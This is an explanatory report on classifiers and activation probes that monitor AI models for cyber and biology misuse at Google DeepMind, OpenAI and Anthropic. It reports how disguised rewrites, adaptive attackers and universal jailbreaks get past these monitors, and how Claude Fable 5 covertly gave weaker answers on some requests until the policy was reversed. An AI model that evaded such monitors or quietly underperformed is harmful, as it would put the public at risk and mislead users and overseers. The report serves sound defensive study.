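| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
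| Ten-token windows (selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The two averaging designs failed on long attacks, as the arithmetic implies. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged about 8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with more heads flagged 82%. The design with ten-token windows missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

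Poorly chosen training settings may explain some of the linear probe's poor performance. In separate tests on academic datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that their linear probe did much worse than an equivalent one from earlier work, and they attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. But bad settings are unlikely to explain why the miss rate jumps from 14% to 99% on long prompts.

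The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Its search tried about 2,500 probe designs and led to taking a maximum, an idea the researchers had not supplied. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe. AlphaEvolve had received feedback on some long prompts during its search, so long prompts were a weaker test of generalization for its design than for the others.

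Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to the larger Gemini models and sometimes better, but Gemini 2.5 Flash does better in their main results. The published error rates reproduce the weighted totals only if misses have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash's total would be about 3.1% and the selected probe's about 4.2%, a wider gap than the published one. In an alternative analysis that gives misses less weight, the selected probe does better, with 0.88% against Flash's 1.32%. The researchers could adjust the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, but they couldn't do the same for Flash because it only answered yes or no.

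The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. On ten million such prompts a day, that would be 70,000 false flags, so a service that blocked everything the probe flagged at this threshold would frustrate many programmers.

### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

One remedy is a cascade with the probe as its first stage. Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange or escalate it, but it can't refuse a request by itself. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the probe also decides the clearest attacks alone, using two thresholds:

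- If f(X) ≤ τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless.
- If τ₁ < f(X) < τ₂, ask the language model.
- If f(X) ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by first assuming that the language model classifies every prompt. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, at each step choosing those that add the least error per language model call saved. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

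Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either classifier alone. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3% for the same setting. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but Flash was much better at recognising newly disguised attacks. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the improvement over Flash alone is uncertain.

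Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade, which sends only some prompts to Flash, can beat Flash's error rate at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. If every prompt cost the same to classify, sending 8% to Flash would cut the cost to about a twelfth, and cutting it to a fiftieth would require sending only 2%. The larger saving therefore probably comes from a setting that gives up a little accuracy. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

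### Attackers who adapt

None of these designs solves the problem of attackers who look for ways around the monitor. In the test of disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request to make its purpose less obvious. Rewriting can accidentally make a request harmless, so an automated grader checked that Gemini's answers were still at least as harmful as those of a version without safety training. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests, and Flash missed 20.7%.

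The researchers had first built a more elaborate attacker that learned from its failures over ten rounds, but it did no better than making the first attempt ten times. This is a problem for a monitor that judges one prompt at a time, because attackers can make up for a lack of skill by trying repeatedly. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%.

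Flash is better at recognizing disguised attacks, but that doesn't help when the probe scores an attack below τ₁, because the cascade then never sends it to Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite other research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. They recommend combining probes with measures based on the user as well as the prompt.

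### What runs on Gemini

The study led to probes for cyber misuse on public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't say which versions or which probe design, and they give no error rates from live traffic. The results above therefore describe only the experiment, and the deployed system could perform better or worse.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, covers three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe study tested only for cyberattacks.

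Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, separates safeguards that act while the model is running from monitoring and account enforcement after launch. It evaluates the misuse safeguards for coverage and for robustness against jailbreaks. The distinction matters because a classifier can recognise every listed kind of harmful request and still fail when somebody disguises one.

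Google also exempts some of the people whom a cyber monitor is most likely to flag by mistake. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google released Argon first to vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program, who get access without guardrails. Gemini 4 Carbon, released later in October 2026, also came with added safeguards and targeted access for defenders, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*. Vetting bases part of the decision on who the user is, which makes sense when the same prompt can be legitimate or criminal. A monitor can still wrongly flag a defender who hasn't been vetted, such as a small company's only security engineer.

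The company also runs a live monitor on its Gemini Spark agent. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that most events flagged in its research on coding agents came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent.

### Finding the harmful part of an agent's work

Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts, and gave each prompt or conversation a single label. An AI agent can take one harmful step in the middle of a long series of harmless ones, and a single label for the whole series doesn't identify which step a probe should be trained to detect.

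Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, address this problem for Beam, a model made by Reflection AI. They name three obstacles to using probes: probes have been less accurate than language models, they have been poor at localisation (identifying the harmful part of a conversation), and scoring every token adds overhead unless the probe runs inside the software that serves the model.

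The Iris Cyber Probe takes the 5,120 activations for each token at one layer of Beam and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then updates a memory of 128 numbers and computes a score from that memory. The probe can therefore use what happened earlier in the session without rereading it. For example, if an agent has just gained access to somebody else's server, that can affect the score of an otherwise routine command to delete files.

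The training data came from 52,387 conversations, including real use, purchased examples and automated red-teaming. A language model divided each conversation into passages, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. It then worked through a fixed series of policy questions to label each passage, leaving it unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. This produced just over a million labelled passages, more than 300 times as many examples as Google DeepMind's 3,175 prompts.

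Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds so that the probe would flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. They compared it with several general language models, including Kimi K3, which read each passage along with the conversation before it:

| Target for harmless conversations flagged | Classifier | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful conversations caught |
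|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% |
| 5% | Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | Iris Cyber Probe | 65.0% | 1.6% | 80.2% |
| 1% | Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 0.9% | 64.9% |

The headline result of 93.1% comes from the looser setting, which flags about one harmless conversation in 20. At the stricter setting, the probe misses a third of harmful passages. At the looser setting, its advantage over Kimi K3 is almost entirely in locating harmful passages, since Kimi K3 recognises nearly as many harmful conversations. The comparison also favoured the probe because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test answers.

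The harmless conversations in that test were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 harmless sessions between real programmers and coding agents, the probe flagged 18 (0.56%) at the looser setting and 3 (0.09%) at the stricter one. The language models flagged fewer, although they judged whole sessions after the fact. They also did better than the probe on isolated requests when the false positive rate had to be low.

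Probes trained on passage labels were much better at locating harm within a conversation than otherwise identical probes trained on whole-conversation labels. Alfano and colleagues scored both kinds on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one training setting, the probe trained on passage labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for the probe trained on whole-conversation labels. The latter was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 compared with 0.947.

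Timing matters too, because stopping an agent after it has done the damage is of little use. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe raised its first flag before the first harmful passage in 279 and during it in 1,586. In the other 963, about a third, the probe raised its first flag after that passage (795) or never raised one (168).

To test the probe against jailbreaks, the researchers replayed the 1,282 attacks that had succeeded out of 15,507 recorded attacks on Beam. The probe flagged all but 87 of these, usually before Beam began to answer, which cuts the success rate across all 15,507 attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker never received feedback from the probe, so this test has the same limitation as Anthropic's replay of recorded attacks. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

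The study also found that another distribution shift lowered performance. A probe trained only on conversations from automated red-teaming scored 0.937 on similar conversations, but 0.698 on real use and purchased examples. Adding those two sources to the training data, while keeping the number of passages about the same, raised the second score to 0.836. A developer with few real examples of misuse would struggle to do the same.

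The probe needs about 688,000 arithmetic operations per token, a tiny fraction of what Beam needs, but it slows serving disproportionately because the software has to move activations around and hold back text until the scores arrive. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing Beam's four graphics processors, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues emphasise the 0.6% figure, but this setup uses five processors instead of four, so the output per processor falls by about a fifth.

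## OpenAI's two-level scanning of biology and cybersecurity requests

OpenAI scans conversations with its strongest models for dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity content in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, compares the content with a written list of threats and decides whether to block it. Messages on other subjects skip this second check, which takes more computing power.

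OpenAI ties these safeguards to the capability ratings in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In July 2025, it rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first to reach "Critical", the top level, in cybersecurity. The two-level design covers Astra and all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the cheapest.

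### One virology question

Suppose a graduate student asks GPT-5.6 Sol why her cultures of a respiratory virus keep dying. She may well be working on a vaccine. But OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of help it restricts for ordinary users, because the same advice could help somebody make a weapon. Her question goes through these steps:

1. The topic classifiers score the message for its subject, not its danger. A question about French grammar would go no further, but hers counts as biology and moves to the second level.
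2. The second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, works out which category of the company's threat taxonomy Sol's reply belongs to, if any. A general explanation of why cells die in culture would probably fall outside the restricted categories. Detailed advice on fixing her experiment would fall inside one.
3. If the category counts as high-risk, the system blocks the reply. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the student can retry on a less capable model.
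4. If her account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI's software reviews it in more depth, and in some cases a person does too.

At the account level, OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent and patterns such as repeated attempts to get usable instructions for something it prohibits. It can respond with extra monitoring, stricter blocking, suspension or a ban. It can also invite the user to apply for verified access, which would be the right outcome for the student. Many people use the models through another company's app, so OpenAI lets that company attach an identifier to each end user's traffic. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the app's other users.

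With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a measure for accounts it considers high-risk. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, more cautious refusal setting that the model learned in training. When OpenAI turns this setting on, the model refuses most of the cybersecurity help it would normally give on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A flag from the monitor can therefore change how the main model treats the user later.

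### Pausing a reply partway

OpenAI added a further check, which it calls an activation classifier, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and kept it in Astra. Like the probes on Gemini, it reads the model's activations instead of its text. OpenAI doesn't say how large its classifiers are or which layers they read.

Some of these classifiers work at the first level as topic classifiers, alongside an updated version of the older ones from GPT-5.5. Others watch for signs that the model is about to write something harmful. When such signs appear, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system ends the reply. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. OpenAI interrupts replies this way only for higher-risk uses, and it sends the worrying conversations to the safety reasoner.

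A false alarm makes a harmless user wait briefly instead of losing the answer, so OpenAI can set a lower threshold than it could if the classifier blocked replies by itself. But the pause can't take back text the user has already seen, so it helps only if the classifier reacts early enough.

OpenAI trains and tunes a separate set of activation classifiers for each model except Luna, which relies on the older topic classifiers and the reasoner. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September 2026, have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna.

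### How the error rates of two levels combine

The system blocks a harmful reply only if both levels catch it. If r₁ is the share of harmful items that the topic classifiers pass on, and r₂ is the share of those that the reasoner then catches, then

share caught = r₁ × r₂

As an example with invented rates, suppose the topic classifiers flag 95% of harmful requests and the reasoner catches 85% of those it receives. Out of 100 harmful requests, the classifiers would pass 95 to the reasoner and miss 5. The reasoner would catch about 81 of the 95 and miss 14. The whole system would therefore miss about 19%, compared with 5% for the classifiers and 15% for the reasoner individually.

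The second level's catch rate has to be measured on items the first level has already flagged. Multiplying two rates that were measured separately gives the right answer only if the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. If each classifier catches 90% when tested alone, the system catches 81% when their mistakes are unrelated, 90% when they miss exactly the same items, and 80% when they never miss the same item.

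The false alarm rates of the two levels also multiply, which is the main benefit of the arrangement. Suppose the topic classifiers send the reasoner 3% of ten million harmless exchanges, and it wrongly blocks 1% of those. That makes 3,000 wrong blocks, or 0.03% of the traffic. But the reasoner has to keep its error rate at 1% on harmless questions about viruses and software flaws, which are the hardest to judge.

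On Sol and Terra, an item goes to the reasoner if any first-level topic classifier flags it, so a harmful item has to get past all of them. If two classifiers each missed 5% of harmful items and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25% would get past both. Misses at this level matter because the reasoner checks only flagged items. A classifier that reads activations may detect the subject of a disguised biology request when one that reads text doesn't. The drawback of acting on any single flag is that more harmless material goes to the reasoner.

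### What OpenAI's figures show

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives the catch rate of the whole system, not of each level, with separate rates for prompts and replies. The last column below is calculated from those two rates and shows the share the system would miss if the prompt check and the reply check made unrelated mistakes and a flag from either counted as a catch.

| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the reply | Caught overall | Missed overall | Expected misses if mistakes were unrelated |
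|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Each level's catch rate must be at least as high as the overall rate, so in cybersecurity both r₁ and r₂ must be at least 80.6%. If the two rates were equal, each would be about 90% in cybersecurity and about 97% in biology.

In both subjects, the system misses about four times as many cases as expected, which suggests that it often misses the same cases in the prompt and in the reply. In cybersecurity, checking the reply as well as the prompt adds less than one percentage point. A likely reason is that an attacker's request can look just like an owner's, a difficulty Google DeepMind also faced. This reading assumes that "overall" means caught in either the prompt or the reply, and that both checks were tested on the same examples.

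OpenAI built the test to be difficult. It combined borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in real use. The miss rates on live traffic could be lower, or higher if attackers find methods that the test didn't include. OpenAI reports no false positive rate beside these figures, so readers can't tell how many legitimate users, such as the graduate student, the system blocks. OpenAI describes the reasoner for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5.

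SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, found a lower catch rate than OpenAI did. It tests models on its own list of biology requests that they should refuse, along with harmless ones that they should answer. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thinks it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%, counting replies that avoid the question without openly refusing. OpenAI may deliberately allow some of these requests, so the gap between 66.2% and OpenAI's 94.8% doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor failed to recognise a third of the dangerous ones.

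Astra also refused more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, 4.7% compared with 1%.

### When the model's own refusals fail

OpenAI trains the main model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. On a test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded unsafely 5.7% of the time. If the monitor missed 5.2% of those unsafe responses, about 0.3% of the requests would get a harmful answer. The 0.3% figure is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests.

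The first of these rates is very different under attack. OpenAI collected jailbreak prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the prompts seeking help with severe biological harm, so nearly all the protection has to come from the monitor. The set was bound to make Sol look bad, since it targeted earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts. Half of the set came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra probably didn't improve just by memorizing old attacks. Since the monitor's design stayed the same, better refusals are probably the main reason Astra is harder to misuse.

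The improvement didn't fully carry over to the next release. OpenAI reported that jailbreak resistance had fallen in both new models, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's November 2026 system card. OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial fix.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason Anthropic does for weapons. OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries less about a jailbreak that works only once. The 19.4% miss rate therefore matters less than how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works every time.

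OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI made repairs, it succeeded on none, though that result applies only to this jailbreak.

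UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Unlike a real attacker, the institute had the exact wording of the policy, the reasoner's written reasoning and immediate feedback on each classifier's decision. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

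Four private companies that tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They could see which stage of the system had blocked a request. Private testers of GPT-5.6 could also see the reasoner's written reasoning, but the card doesn't mention such access for Astra's testers. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and added countermeasures.

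### A classifier that reads its policy

The safety reasoner is private, but OpenAI has released two similar models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that anyone can download. OpenAI trained them to label content by reasoning from a policy that the operator includes in the input with the text to be judged. A forum for virologists and a homework app could therefore use the same model with different rules.

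To change the rules of a fixed classifier, the operator has to retrain it on new examples, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5. If the model reads a written policy instead, the operator can edit a paragraph of the policy and apply the new rule to the next request. The operator still has to test the edit, because a wording mistake would also take effect immediately.

This flexibility makes each decision slower. A fixed classifier produces a score after reading the text once, while a reasoning model has to write out its reasoning first. If it writes 300 tokens at 150 tokens a second, the check takes two seconds, plus the time to read the policy. The purpose-built guards in the *BELLS-O* table took about a fifth of a second or less. A two-second delay on every message would annoy users, which is a good reason to run a fast topic classifier first.

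If a reasoner returns only a category, the operator also has no threshold to adjust. The operator has to rewrite the policy and hope the borderline cases move in the intended direction.

Public weights let outsiders check how consistently such a model applies a written rule, but they also let attackers practise on it. How much that practice would help against OpenAI's private reasoner depends on how alike the two models are, and OpenAI says only that they are similar.

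### Exceptions for verified researchers

The graduate student might get her answer if her university joined Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI's programme for life-science organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended work, then allows some of the higher-risk answers that it blocks for others. Trusted Access for Cyber does the same for security work and also accepts individuals who verify their identity. OpenAI still monitors members of both programmes and blocks the most dangerous categories.

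The strongest evidence for such programmes is how much legitimate work the ordinary safeguards prevent. Defenders often need a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the configuration for verified defenders. On authorised attack exercises, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Without an exception for defenders, OpenAI would have to choose between blocking nearly all of this work and allowing it for everyone.

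The same figures show what a criminal would gain from a stolen account. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. It also limits what the configuration allows. In a separate test of a wider range of cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%. Neither measure helps much against a verified employee who misuses permitted tools, because an identity check can't predict what someone will do later. The biology programme vets organisations, so a competent researcher without a suitable employer may have no way to qualify.

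Relaxing the classifiers also means relying more on the model's own refusals, which can fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests using requests for help in evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With the biology classifiers turned off, earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some of the other cases, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio points out that the help could still have been useful for dangerous sequences.

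With the production safeguards on, every version refused every request, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak can bypass the classifiers and OpenAI can disable them for trusted users. OpenAI says its access programmes keep specific blocks in place, so what a verified user could have got from the early version would have depended on whether those blocks covered these requests.

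## Claude Fable 5: flagged requests sent to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through its answers. Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations that defend important software, and Anthropic planned a similar arrangement for biomedical researchers.

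Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer sure that this was enough. In its tests, the strongest sign that the new model could stand in for a rare expert came from a plant biology exercise. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease with Mythos 5's help. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Six pairs are too few to prove much, but a model that can replace a specialist in a defensive project might do the same in a weapons programme. Anthropic therefore set Fable to send most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to a weaker model.

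### Where a flagged request goes

In the Claude apps, a flagged request went automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, the newest Opus model at the time, and the app notified the user. When a flagged request came from a company's product built on Fable through Anthropic's programming interface, the system by default blocked it and returned a category for the refusal, according to the model's system card. Developers had to switch on fallback or write code to retry the request elsewhere. If they did neither, a customer with a harmless question might see only an error.

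Fallback is easier on harmless users than a refusal, but it prevents misuse only where the weaker model is much worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which it ran on Mythos 5 without safeguards, suggest that the gap varies a great deal:

| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
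| ExploitBench | Steps completed towards full control of a browser component | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw unaided and use it at least to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 removes most of the ability Fable 5 adds in writing browser exploits. But Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws, so sending those requests to it prevents little harm, and an honest user loses little.

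The classifiers reliably recognised this kind of work when nobody disguised it, flagging 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts. On average, the flag came only after 27 of a possible 300 turns, so Fable had done some of the early work by then. Anthropic reports that Fable made no progress on its offensive cyber tasks in a stricter test mode that blocked replies outright.

### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests flagged must have been lower. Suppose a session has 20 requests and each has the same independent chance q of a flag. Then

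1 − (1 − q)^20 = 0.05

gives q ≈ 0.26%, about five times the 0.05% that Anthropic's cascade for weapons questions flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real figure depends on how long sessions are, and flags probably cluster, since somebody who asks one biology question often asks another.

How the flags are distributed across subjects matters more than the average rate. If 40 in every 1,000 sessions concern biology or security, a classifier that flags only those 40 has the same 4% trigger rate as one that wrongly flags 4% of sessions at random on every subject. Fable 5 was closer to the first case. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

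Some flagged questions had little to do with biology. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Fable how misinformation about cancer spreads online, Claude switched to Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and said they could reroute some legitimate scientific and security work.

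### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against people using it to build competing frontier models. The requests it covered included work on pretraining systems (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model), software that spreads training across many computers, and AI chip design. Unlike the other safeguards, this one gave users no notice when they triggered it, although the original system card disclosed that Fable would "limit effectiveness" on such requests. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

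Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might then build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but an unenforced rule mainly restrains companies that are willing to obey it, so Anthropic wanted a safeguard as well. It probably hid the safeguard because users who were notified would know which requests to rephrase.

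AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Their objection is strong. A user who gets a notice knows that the answer came from a weaker model and can go elsewhere. Without a notice, a researcher who gets bad code can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model made a mistake or a classifier fired. The researcher could lose days to a bug that the safeguard caused, or publish a wrong conclusion about what the model can do. Anthropic would also learn less about its own errors, because people don't report false positives they can't see. People outside the 0.03% would also have a reason to distrust their answers, because they couldn't be sure they were outside it.

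Anthropic reversed the policy within a day or so. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize," it told WIRED, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The system card of 11 June describes the replacement, a visible fallback to Opus like the one for biology. In the same card, Anthropic admits that it put the robustness and coverage of all these classifiers ahead of their precision to launch sooner. Making the safeguard visible let affected users see its false positives but didn't correct them.

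Critics disagreed about whether that was enough. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible filters oversensitive but within Anthropic's rights, and objected mainly to the hidden one. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. The argument for dropping it is stronger than it would be for weapons, because building language models is legal, ordinary work and Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development is. Anthropic also gains commercially when rivals can't use its best model, and it calls these "competitive use safeguards" in one system card heading. The safety reason may still be sincere, but the commercial interest is a good reason to let customers see when the rule applies to them.

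### The bypass and the export controls

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The US Department of Commerce issued the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

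The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases in the industry would halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process.

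Anthropic then checked whether other models could produce what the bypass had released. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. This is good evidence that the reported answers gave an attacker nothing new, but it doesn't show whether the same approach could have produced something worse, which a government would reasonably want to know.

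Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after an approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's main defence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is that the Amazon researchers had reached only the classifier's "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

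Some invented scores show how a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose that clearly harmful requests score above 0.8, ambiguous ones between 0.5 and 0.8, and probably harmless ones between 0.3 and 0.5, and that the threshold is 0.3. A jailbreak that lowers any score by 0.15 lets through requests that used to score up to 0.45, all of which are probably harmless. With the threshold at 0.5, the same jailbreak would let through ambiguous requests that used to score up to 0.65. The margin doesn't help against a much stronger jailbreak. One that lowers scores by 0.6 would take a harmful request from 0.85 to 0.25, which is below both thresholds.

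Anthropic therefore sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only material in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous material. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic classifies every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others has four criteria:

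- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic proposed the scale after the episode, so its rating is not an independent check. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

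### What a block rate of over 99% covers

Fable returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the reported technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is the catch rate for one known attack, measured after the developers had studied that attack and trained the classifier against it. It shows that the repair worked. Suppose fifty techniques could get past the old safeguards, and the new classifier stops one of them 99% of the time but has no effect on the others. The figure would be correct, and 49 techniques would still work. The new training might also help the classifier catch other kinds of disguised requests, but the figure doesn't measure that.

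In Fable's launch tests, an outside partner combined harmful cyber requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. By the third day after launch, the government had heard of a technique that got past the safeguards. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the partner asked for more dangerous help than the Amazon researchers obtained. But they show that the partner's zero was not a general failure rate for the safeguards.

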